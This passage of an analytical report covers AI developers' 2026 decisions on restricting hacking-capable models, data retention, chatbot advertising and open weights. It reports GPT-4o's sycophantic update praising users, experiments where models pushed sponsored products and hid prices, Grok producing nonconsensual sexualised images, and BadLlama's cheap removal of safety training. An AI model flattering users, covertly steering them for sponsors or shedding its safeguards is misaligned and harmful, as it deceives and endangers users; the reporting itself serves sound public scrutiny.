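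The programme is now called Daybreak. Individuals need a paid subscription, a physical security key and a completed identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check includes government identification. Organisations apply separately and describe the defensive work they want to do. According to OpenAI's help pages, approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test.

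Daybreak has two levels. With Daybreak Blue, some of OpenAI's models, including GPT-6 Sol, refuse fewer security requests. Daybreak Red extends this to the stronger GPT-6 Astra and gives organisations access to a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Organisations need further approval to use the newer GPT-6 Cyber and must connect from approved network addresses. OpenAI still blocks some requests at both levels.

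The restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model OpenAI announced on 26 June, began instead with a request from the US government, and customers needed government clearance, Fortune (2026) reported. About 20 partners got access at first, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. OpenAI agreed to the request, but in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) it objected to making such a process permanent because it "keeps the best tools from users", including defenders. The company also said that Sol had not reached the highest cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. The government then cleared the model for general release, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it would launch on 9 July.

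The limits also covered two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which customers could already use, so holding Terra back probably did little for security.

Google does not appear to have restricted a Gemini model in the same way. It may not have had a model with comparable hacking skills at the time, so this may not reflect a difference in policy. Google joined Glasswing as a partner and is helping Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

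### Danger, scarce compute or a sales strategy

Anthropic says it restricted Mythos because the model was dangerous. Sceptics can point to two other possible reasons. The company was short of compute in the spring of 2026, and a large model is expensive to run. Restricting access could also help sell the model, because customers may pay more for something few others can have. Fortune (2026) suggested in April that withholding the model could pay off in the long run for Anthropic, which was preparing to list its shares.

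| Explanation | Price | Timing | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Low or subsidised for defenders | Wider access when safeguards are ready; dangerous uses stay restricted | Organisations that can fix important software, even if they pay little |
| Scarce compute | High until capacity grows | Wider access when capacity grows; limits on all heavy use | A small number of users, whatever their work |
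| Selling scarcity | High, and higher for the restricted version | Restriction lasts as long as it helps sales | The largest customers first |

Mythos Preview's original price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens is consistent with both a shortage of compute and a premium for exclusive access. In June, though, Anthropic set the same price for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, at $10 and $50. A company charging a premium for exclusivity would have charged more for Mythos 5, which few customers could get. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices for the latest restricted model starting at $8 and $40, about a third of Mythos Preview's.

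A company that restricted the model only to save compute would have had little reason to give away $100 million of credits, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organisations. But the credits are only weak evidence of other motives, because they cost Anthropic less than $100 million to honour. Its average serving cost in the first half of 2026 was about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, and at that rate the credits would use only $15 million of compute. The true cost was higher if Anthropic could have sold the same compute to someone else, as it probably could that spring.

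The timing gives some support to both explanations for the restricted release, danger and limited compute. Anthropic said in April that a general release depended on better safeguards, and it released Fable 5 with new safeguards nine weeks later. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Limited compute explains why subscribers on fixed monthly plans could use Fable 5 at no extra cost only until 22 June. Anthropic planned to make it a standard part of those plans again when it had enough capacity. Businesses that paid by volume had no such limit.

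A shortage of compute cannot explain why Anthropic kept hacking restricted after the general release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a security question should need roughly the same computing power on either. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners when it released Fable 5.1 to the public in September. Anthropic did the same with version 5.2 in November.

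The list of partners is harder to interpret. It includes three of Anthropic's main compute suppliers, and nearly all the launch partners are very large companies. Anthropic had good commercial reasons to please them. But those companies also maintain much of the software that everyone else uses, so a programme concerned only with security would have included many of them too. The inclusion of the Linux Foundation and open-source maintainers is stronger evidence for the danger explanation, because they are unlikely to become large customers. The water and power suppliers that joined in June also fit that explanation, though they could become customers.

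The dates of Anthropic's listing do little to settle whether sales explain the restriction. The company filed its draft prospectus the day before it expanded Glasswing and eight days before it launched Fable 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* presents the launch as a way to show investors that Anthropic could sell its strongest model safely. If that was the aim, Anthropic had a commercial reason to end the restriction, whereas the sales explanation needs a reason to keep it.

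Danger best explains what Anthropic restricted, and compute partly explains how quickly ordinary subscribers got the rest. The publicity was probably a welcome benefit. Sol also partly fits this reading. At $5 and $30, it cost much less than Fable 5, and OpenAI wanted to sell it more widely, but the government's security concerns prevented that.

Some of Fable 5's limits look more self-interested. The classifiers against distillation protect the public from poorly guarded copies, but they also protect Anthropic from competitors. Anthropic had also secretly limited what Fable 5 would do for AI researchers and developers. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company reversed this within about a day of the launch, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A developer worried about AI that speeds up AI research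 could have a safety reason for such a limit, but customers could not judge whether that was the reason because the limit was secret.

### What the delay cost Anthropic

Amodei has said that Anthropic lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back. The dates partly support him. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored higher than any other model on a variety of coding tests. By 26 June, OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a hacking test, while using about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI planned to put Sol on general sale on 9 July, 93 days after the Mythos announcement. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than two weeks of those 93 days.

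Anthropic's own decision accounts for 63 of those days, and the government's order for another 18. The order interrupted sales of a model that Anthropic already considered safe enough, so those 18 days don't reflect the company's willingness to wait.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic could have earned from an earlier release, because it was already short of compute. Selling Mythos to everyone would have meant selling less of something else, so the gain would have come mainly from higher prices. An earlier release might also have kept some of the customers who later moved to OpenAI.

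Holding the model back did not slow Anthropic's technical work either. Its own scientists used Mythos 5 to design candidate drugs, for example. OpenAI would have been developing Sol anyway, and an early release could even have shortened Anthropic's lead by giving rivals more of Mythos's answers to train on. Anthropic mostly gave up time in which it could have sold a better model than anyone else had.

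The lost time may also have contributed to Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, though thezvi points to other causes, such as customers' dislike of three Claude Opus models. Amodei is probably right that the delay was costly, but no one can reliably estimate the cost from public evidence.

### Thirty days of stored data

Anthropic's least popular safeguard was its decision to keep customers' requests and the models' answers for 30 days. The rule covered Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, including when customers used them through other companies' cloud services. Many businesses pay for AI on the condition that the developer deletes this data immediately, an arrangement known as zero data retention. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it.

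The rule has a plausible safety purpose. A classifier that examines one exchange at a time can miss an attacker who splits a harmful task into many innocent-looking requests. With stored data, Anthropic can look for patterns across requests and find out how a successful jailbreak worked. But a bank or law firm may be unable to let a supplier keep confidential material for a month.

Anthropic knew the rule would annoy customers. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company wrote that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. In August, OpenAI announced zero data retention for its models, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Anthropic discusses the problem with Fable in its prospectus, and thezvi lists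 it among the company's difficulties in the third quarter.

On 23 November, four days after its shares began trading, Anthropic introduced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Businesses still have to store the data for 30 days, but they can keep it with their own cloud provider and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the data for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, it alerts the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer can read the data and decide what to do.

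This should work well if an outsider has taken over a customer's account, because the customer will want to stop the attack. It is much weaker if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic could presumably close the account, but would have to do so without seeing the evidence.

The original rule is some of the best evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial loss for a safety measure, because Anthropic introduced it while preparing to sell shares and no law required it. But the rule did not start a race to the top, because OpenAI did the opposite. Anthropic softened the rule less than six months after announcing it. The new system was only partly a retreat, since it preserves some monitoring and more than 100 customers helped develop it. Still, competition for business customers evidently limited how long Anthropic could impose an unpopular precaution alone.

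### Who is shut out

Vetting favours organisations that a developer already knows or can easily check. Glasswing began with about 50 of them. Anthropic opened a three-level application process for Mythos to security professionals on 6 October, six months after the first partners got access. Until then, a small software company had no regular way to apply, even if it had equally urgent flaws to fix.

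Independent researchers have found many important software flaws, but they may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate without an employer to vouch for them. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company described applying for access to do personal research. The identity check succeeded, but OpenAI refused the application, and its support staff could not help. Anthropic's programme had accepted the same person immediately. One complaint is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that two developers can reach opposite decisions about the same applicant.

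Foreign users have had the least predictable access. The Commerce Department's order excluded them by nationality, even if they worked for an American company. When Mythos 5 became available again, American organisations got it first. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. A hospital in an excluded country may run the same software as an American hospital and will face the same attackers.

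Supporters of restricted release reply that defenders need a head start and that people outside the programme also benefit. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find and repair a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update is safer. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 critical flaws by June, according to LeoDex. Giving everyone the model at once would also have helped attackers, who need only one unfixed flaw.

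This is a good reason for a short delay, but it applies more to widely used software than to programs that a small company wrote for itself, which get no attention from Microsoft or the Linux Foundation. A patch can also endanger users who are slow to install it, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. Anyone with a similar model could write an attack just as quickly on a hospital that takes weeks to install updates.

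The head start lasts only until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. Sol came close to Mythos Preview on one test in under three months, even though Anthropic still predicted in June that rivals would need 6 to 12 months. OpenAI vets users who want fewer restrictions on hacking, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose who uses it. This is one reason Moonshot later removed hacking material from the training of its open model. Small firms and independent researchers therefore have a strong case for early access, while they can still use it to repair their own systems before attackers catch up.

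## Advertising and engagement in ChatGPT and Grok

Anthropic offered its strongest model to vetted organisations, but almost anyone can use ChatGPT, and most users don't pay. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements to some of these non-paying users, which gave it another reason to care how much they use ChatGPT. Elon Musk's xAI had to decide in January 2026 who could use Grok's image generator, after people had used it to undress strangers in photographs.

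### Why free users lead to advertising

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and more than 100 million customers pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). About 8 per cent of users therefore pay. The share was 6 to 7 per cent in February, judging by the figures in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), which counts both consumer subscribers and business users. Roughly 1.1 billion people still pay nothing. OpenAI spent $3.9 billion on answering free users in 2025, or about $4.50 per free user.

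When a subscriber pays a fixed fee, heavier use raises the developer's costs but not its revenue. Advertising can make heavier use profitable. In a hypothetical example, an answer costs 0.2 cents of compute, and the developer earns 3 cents from an advertisement on one answer in ten. Each answer then brings in 0.3 cents on average, so each additional question adds 0.1 cents of profit. If the advertisement earned only 1 cent, longer conversations would increase the developer's loss.

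Subscriptions also reward engagement to some extent, since people who use a chatbot every day are more likely to start paying and to keep paying. Advertising rewards the quality of the model as well as the time people spend with it. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of AI platforms that combine subscriptions and advertising, points out that a better model can better identify what a user wants to buy, which can make an advertisement more valuable. But the user also loses more when an advertisement gets in the way of a better answer. The developer has to keep the free version useful enough to attract advertisers, but not so good that nobody upgrades.

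Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called advertising a "last resort". When he confirmed the plan to put ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, he cited the cost of infrastructure and the need to serve people who prefer not to pay, according to Storyboard18. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports that competition had led Altman to declare a "code red" in December 2025 and postpone advertising so that staff could improve ChatGPT.

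The business has since grown quickly, reaching $100 million in annualised revenue within two months and $1 billion by the end of August. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that it then passed $2 billion in November and briefly reached $3 billion on Cyber Monday, a major shopping day. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, said she did not want to "oversell" a figure taken from a single day.

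Advertising earns OpenAI $2 billion a year, which is about 4 per cent of its revenue and less than $2 for each free user. That $2 billion would have covered about half the cost of free users in 2025. OpenAI made large losses that year and is now missing its revenue targets, so it has good reason to show more advertisements. It plans to do so, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

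In December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that revenue would replace weekly users as the company's main measure of success. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports that OpenAI will keep the free version but sometimes build new capabilities for paying customers first. The shift to revenue could reduce the pressure to maximise use for its own sake, but it also makes access depend more openly on what a user is worth to the company.

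### OpenAI's rules for advertisements

OpenAI published its advertising principles before it sold any advertisements. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promises to label advertisements and keep them separate, not to let them influence answers, and never to sell users' data to advertisers. It also says that it puts trust ahead of revenue and that "we do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

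Only adults on ChatGPT's free version and its cheap Go subscription see advertisements. OpenAI excludes anyone who gives an age under 18 or whom its software predicts to be under 18. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company chooses advertisements based on the current conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to advertisements. Users can turn off personalisation, or avoid advertisements altogether by paying for a more expensive plan or accepting fewer free messages a day.

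At first, OpenAI also ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April, two months after the launch, it stopped blocking ads by default near medical, legal and financial advice. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) found that the company had changed its rules four times between March and August without correcting the promise in its launch announcement. OpenAI still doesn't allow ads near political content or conversations about personal or mental health.

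SE Ranking, a marketing firm, tested 50,006 commercial questions in July and saw advertisements on 26 per cent of them, and on 29 per cent of those about healthcare. The figures show that the narrower rule leaves a lot of room for advertising, but not that OpenAI broke its rules, because the healthcare questions were about things to buy and may not have included any personal problems.

OpenAI's promise never to sell users' data is also narrower than some users may assume. Advertisers can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts, according to a 404 Media investigation summarised in The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей, которые загружают рекламодатели*. Advertisers can target the people on a list only if it produces more than 25,000 matches. They don't learn who matched, and OpenAI says it normally deletes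 the files within a day. This is consistent with the promise, but it is a familiar form of online advertising, used in a service where people confide a great deal.

The most important rules may still hold, as no public evidence shows that an advertiser has changed one of ChatGPT's answers. But OpenAI relaxed the limit on sensitive topics within months, when advertising was still a tiny part of its business, so the remaining limits will be harder to keep if investors come to depend on that revenue.

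### Claude, Google and Meta

In February 2026, days before OpenAI launched advertising in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements. It argued that people tell an assistant personal things and that advertising would give the company a reason to prolong conversations. It also used its first Super Bowl campaign to mock OpenAI's plan, according to Insider.gr's *OpenAI*. Anthropic did not rule out advertising permanently, but said it would explain its reasons if it had to revisit the decision.

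The table shows the companies' official positions in May 2026, as collected in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026).

| Service | Paid advertisements | How the company chooses or uses them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers, for free and Go users | Matches them to the conversation and, if the user allows it, past chats |
| Claude | None | Promises that advertisers will not influence answers |
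| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and in some countries inside the AI summary | Uses Google's existing advertising auctions |
| Meta AI | None disclosed in chats | May use chats to personalise advertisements on Meta's other services |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below answers | Uses the whole conversation |

Google's Gemini app is missing because Qiu and Mei found no official advertising product for it. The source of a company's income does not fully explain these policies, since on that basis Gemini should have carried advertisements before ChatGPT did. Google instead put them around AI summaries in its search engine, where it already had advertisers and an audience that expected them. It sells more than $80 billion of advertising a quarter, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*, so it can afford to keep advertisements out of Gemini for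 a while, whereas OpenAI needed the money sooner. Meta can profit from a conversation without placing an advertisement in it, because it can use what the user says to help sell advertisements on Instagram.

Anthropic's pledge fits its stated values, but it also costs the company little revenue. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it listed its shares. At $2 per customer a year, advertising would bring in $80 million, or about 0.1 per cent of its annualised revenue in the third quarter. Claude's users may be worth more to advertisers than ChatGPT's, but even ten times as much would add only about 1 per cent. The pledge would be better evidence of the company's values if Claude had a billion free users, because Anthropic would then be giving up much more revenue.

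### The update that flattered users

OpenAI had problems related to engagement long before it sold advertisements. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. They posted examples of it admiring absurd business plans and applauding someone who had stopped taking medication. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree "sycophancy".

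OpenAI published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. After pretraining, the company improves a model by giving its answers numerical rewards, which combine several measures of quality. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

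A small change in how training rewards answers can change which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main measure and 5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If only the main measure counts, the honest answer earns 8 and the flattering one 6. If user approval makes up 40 per cent of the reward, the honest answer earns 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2. Training then makes flattering answers more common, even though nobody at the company asked for them.

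The new version had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision. It changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It also promised to treat such problems as a reason to stop a launch, even when the metrics looked good.

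Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times in November 2025 that the flattering version had won the trial partly because people who received it were more likely to come back the next day. OpenAI had mentioned usage patterns only in passing in its own account. The newspaper also described an October 2025 memo in which the head of ChatGPT told staff that a safer version was not connecting with users and set a goal of raising daily use by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

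This reporting, which relied partly on unnamed employees, suggests that OpenAI measured success in a way that favoured a flattering model, but it doesn't show that the company set out to build one. Advertising cannot be the cause, because ChatGPT had no ads until nine months after the update, and the pursuit of growth and subscriptions was enough to encourage flattery without them.

Users pushed OpenAI both away from effusive models and back toward them. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, partly because of public ridicule. But when it replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that it restored the old model for paying customers almost at once. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

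### Flattery and sponsored advice in experiments

Controlled experiments help explain why user ratings misled OpenAI. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a model that tended to take their side or one that was more likely to challenge them. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

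| Measure | Effect of the flattering model, in points |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.08 |
| Willingness to use the model again | +0.51 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.38 |
| Trust in the model's moral judgement | +0.31 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.29 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.53 |

People preferred the model that made them less likely to settle their quarrel. Training on these ratings would therefore push a model towards flattery, and a developer that tracked how many people wanted to return would see the change as a success. The effect on willingness to return is fairly precise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.76 points, but it comes from a single conversation, and people don't always do what they say they will. The New York Times' report on daily returns is useful partly because it covers actual behaviour.

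Advertising could add a different conflict, between a company's interests and its users'. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues instructed models to favour sponsored products, then had them help users who would have been better off with something else. Most of the models put the company first in at least some situations. In 83 per cent of trials, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much. When the user had already chosen what to buy, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 94 per cent of trials. Qwen 3 Next hid unfavourable prices in 24 per cent of trials.

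*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the four experiments on twelve models. A user request of about thirty tokens to compare the options removed every model's preference for sponsored products. This did not work for sponsored products that are harmful in themselves, and better-informed users and comparison services would do little to help there. Most people will not know to ask for a comparison.

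OpenAI says that it chooses ChatGPT's advertisements separately from answers, so these experiments don't describe how its advertising works. But they show why that separation matters. If a developer told its model to favour sponsors, the model would often do so, and Qiu and Mei cite research in which users frequently failed to notice advertisements written into a chatbot's replies.

### Lawsuits, age checks and adult content

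Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that it had designed GPT-4o to encourage dependence and had rushed the model's safety tests. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Raine had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

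On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Engagement and safety conflict most directly here, because the people who spend the most time with the chatbot may get the weakest protection.

| Date | Lawsuits and official action | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue | Says it will introduce parental controls |
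| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands information from seven companies about chatbots and children; the Senate holds a hearing | Announces age prediction; launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | | Announces erotic content for verified adults, planned for December |
| November 2025 | Seven more lawsuits, four of them over deaths | |
| January 2026 | | Launches age prediction in most countries |
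| March 2026 | | Shelves erotic content |
| June 2026 | State attorneys general investigate | Says it is cooperating |

Parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and switch off features such as memory. OpenAI can also alert the parent if it detects signs of serious distress. Age prediction estimates whether a user is under 18 from clues such as when they are active and how old the account is. Adults wrongly treated as minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

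Both changes came after the Raine lawsuit, and OpenAI launched the parental controls within five weeks of it. The timing strongly suggests that legal pressure at least accelerated them. The lawsuit was not OpenAI's only reason to act, since the company had rolled back GPT-4o four months before it and had also made smaller changes earlier, such as adding break reminders during long sessions.

Age prediction also has commercial uses. OpenAI needs it to keep advertisements away from minors, and would have needed it to sell erotic conversations to adults. Altman presented the erotic content as treating adults like adults once the company could tell them apart from children. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the system had at one stage mistaken about 12 per cent of minors for adults. ChatGPT has so many young users that this error rate could have exposed millions of them to erotic conversations.

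OpenAI postponed the erotic content twice, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. No court or regulator had ordered this. OpenAI was then cutting side projects to concentrate on coding and business customers, and advisers and investors had doubts about the plan. Advertising may also have mattered, because ad space in a chatbot that offered erotic conversations would have been harder to sell. OpenAI's *Ad policies* bans advertisements for dating apps and adult companions, and cites brand safety as one reason for its stricter rules in sensitive categories.

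New York subpoenaed OpenAI for records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors as part of a single inquiry, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026).

### Sexualised images from Grok

xAI, which had released Grok 4 without a safety report, took the opposite approach to sexual content. Grok had a "spicy" mode, and it answered requests in public on Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women with requests to undress them, and Grok posted the results where anyone could see them.

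The research group AI Forensics examined images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. More than half of them showed people in "minimal attire", 81 per cent of whom appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. About 2 per cent appeared to be 18 or younger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats this figure as a minimum, but the Center extrapolated it from a sample, so the true number could be higher or lower.

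UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images* reports that Musk first responded to the criticism with laughing emojis. On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's public account, but people could still make images for free in the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's office said the change had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

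Regulators moved quickly at first. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*, and later opened a formal investigation. On 12 January, the British regulator Ofcom began investigating whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service and had removed illegal images quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026). In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw from the service.

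On 14 January, the day California's attorney general announced an investigation, X said it would stop Grok's account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The rule applied to paying users as well. The restrictions worked poorly at first. When Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues and told Grok that the people shown had not consented, it still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests.

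The legal cases have moved more slowly than the first responses. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates in October, nine months after its investigation began. The EU has since banned AI tools that digitally undress people, effective from the first week of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or should have enforced the Digital Services Act, which already required X to assess and reduce such risks. The ban makes it easier to show that a tool is illegal, but it will not help much if investigations still take a year.

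### Payment as a safeguard

X argued that limiting Grok's image generation to subscribers made abusers easier to hold accountable. A payment card gives investigators a name to look for, and many people will not pay for something they would have tried for free, so the limit probably reduced the number of abusive images on X.

As a safeguard, though, the payment requirement had obvious gaps. Anyone could avoid it by using the Grok app, and subscribers could keep making the same images until the new rules of 14 January. Identifying the user afterward also does little for the person in the photograph, because the image may already have spread. A company that wanted payment mainly to deter abuse would have required it everywhere and also blocked the abusive requests.

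The limit helped xAI commercially by saving the compute that free users had been consuming and giving them a reason to subscribe. X kept the subscription requirement for Grok's account after announcing rules against the worst images, which would make sense if it wanted the revenue, a record of its users' identities, or both. Without figures for new subscriptions, it is hard to say how much money was involved. But the first response to the scandal was to charge for a dangerous feature without changing it, so the payment requirement mainly rationed access.

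OpenAI's Daybreak programme also requires individuals to pay, but it checks their identity and still blocks some requests, which are safeguards that payment can support but cannot replace.

### Do business customers reward caution?

A common view is that business customers push developers towards caution, while consumers push them towards engagement. The contrast between Claude and ChatGPT seems to support this. A company that buys AI to write software wants correct code and pays for every token, so it doesn't want its staff to chat longer than necessary. The flattering update to ChatGPT came from a developer that was measuring how often consumers returned.

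However, businesses mainly reward reliability, and they resist precautions that inconvenience them. Anthropic's rule on storing data for 30 days was unpopular with the customers who were supposed to value the company's caution, and competition for those customers helped weaken the rule. The Grok scandal did not deter government buyers. On the day Ofcom opened its investigation, the US defence secretary announced that the Pentagon would add Grok to its networks.

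Selling to consumers doesn't always lead developers to put engagement ahead of caution. Google and Meta depend on advertising, but their models refused the requests that Grok accepted. Google's assistant carried no advertisements while ChatGPT did. OpenAI gave up erotic content even though it would probably have kept some users talking longer and persuaded others to pay.

Advertisers complicate the claim further, because they pay for consumers' attention but behave like cautious business customers. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* quotes an agency executive who said finance brands approached ChatGPT "with a big dose of caution". Advertisers are cautious to protect their own reputations, so their caution works best against content that would embarrass them in public. It would have given OpenAI a reason to avoid pornography, but probably not flattery,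 which users enjoy in private conversations that advertisers never see.

The type of customer therefore affects which problems a developer notices and how soon, but it doesn't reliably predict how careful the developer will be overall. xAI and OpenAI both sell subscriptions to consumers. OpenAI restored its old model within days of complaints that the new one flattered users, while X first responded to a much more serious harm by charging for the feature that caused it. The companies' sources of income don't easily explain this difference, and the people in charge of each company probably mattered more.

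## Releasing or withholding model weights: Meta and the Chinese developers

When a model runs only on servers its developer controls, the developer can charge for access, vet users and switch the model off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of that control and much of the revenue. Meta published the weights of its Llama models until 2025, kept its first 2026 models closed, and started publishing some weights again in August 2026. Alibaba now keeps its strongest models closed, while Moonshot and DeepSeek still publish the weights of theirs.

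### Why a company gives a model away

A company can gain from giving a product away if that makes something it depends on cheaper. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and uses AI to choose what people see. In a July 2024 essay, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that because selling access to models was not Meta's business, publishing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), though it would hurt a company that sells a closed model. He also expected outsiders to make Llama better and cheaper to run, and he did not want Meta to depend on a rival's model the way its apps depend on Apple's phones.

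Cloud companies have a different reason to release model weights, which is that a developer who tries a free model on a laptop may later rent servers for heavier work. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described free models and server rentals as complementary. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times by January 2026.

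Open weights also help Chinese developers cope with a shortage of chips and a lack of trust abroad. Other companies can serve the model on their own chips, and a foreign bank that would not send its data to a server in China can run the model on its own machines.

The drawback of releasing weights is that other companies can sell the same model. Z.ai's share of GLM 5.3 Flash's use on OpenRouter fell by three quarters as a result. To earn as much from access as it would have with its original share, Z.ai would need four times as much total use at the same price, and competition between sellers tends to lower the price.

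Moonshot has tried to recover some of this money through its licence. Under the terms for Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, a company that sells access to models and whose group earns more than $20 million in any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot (quoted in Willison, 2026). Moonshot wants up to 30 per cent of revenue, according to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, which cites Reuters.

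Royalties could greatly increase a developer's share of what customers spend on its models. If DeepSeek charged other companies 30 per cent of their sales of its models, its share would rise from an estimated 8 per cent to almost 36, and the sellers would still pay for the chips. This is an upper limit, since small sellers would be exempt and large ones would bargain. Royalties also create legal risk. Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, points out that contracts with American companies bring Moonshot much more firmly within reach of American courts.

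### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anthropic switched Fable 5 off and added a classifier before bringing it back. Moonshot could not do this with Kimi K3, because thousands of people may hold copies, and anyone running a copy can leave out the misuse classifiers.

A model's own refusals are more deeply embedded, but further training can remove them. *BadLlama*, a 2023 paper, describes how researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The model already had dangerous knowledge and had only been trained not to reveal it, so the researchers did not have to teach it any.

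A developer can get more lasting protection by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering texts related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data for small models. The models withstood further training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than ordinary refusal training could resist. They could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the request. Material on hacking is probably harder to filter out than material on biological weapons, because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

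### Meta closes its models and then reopens some

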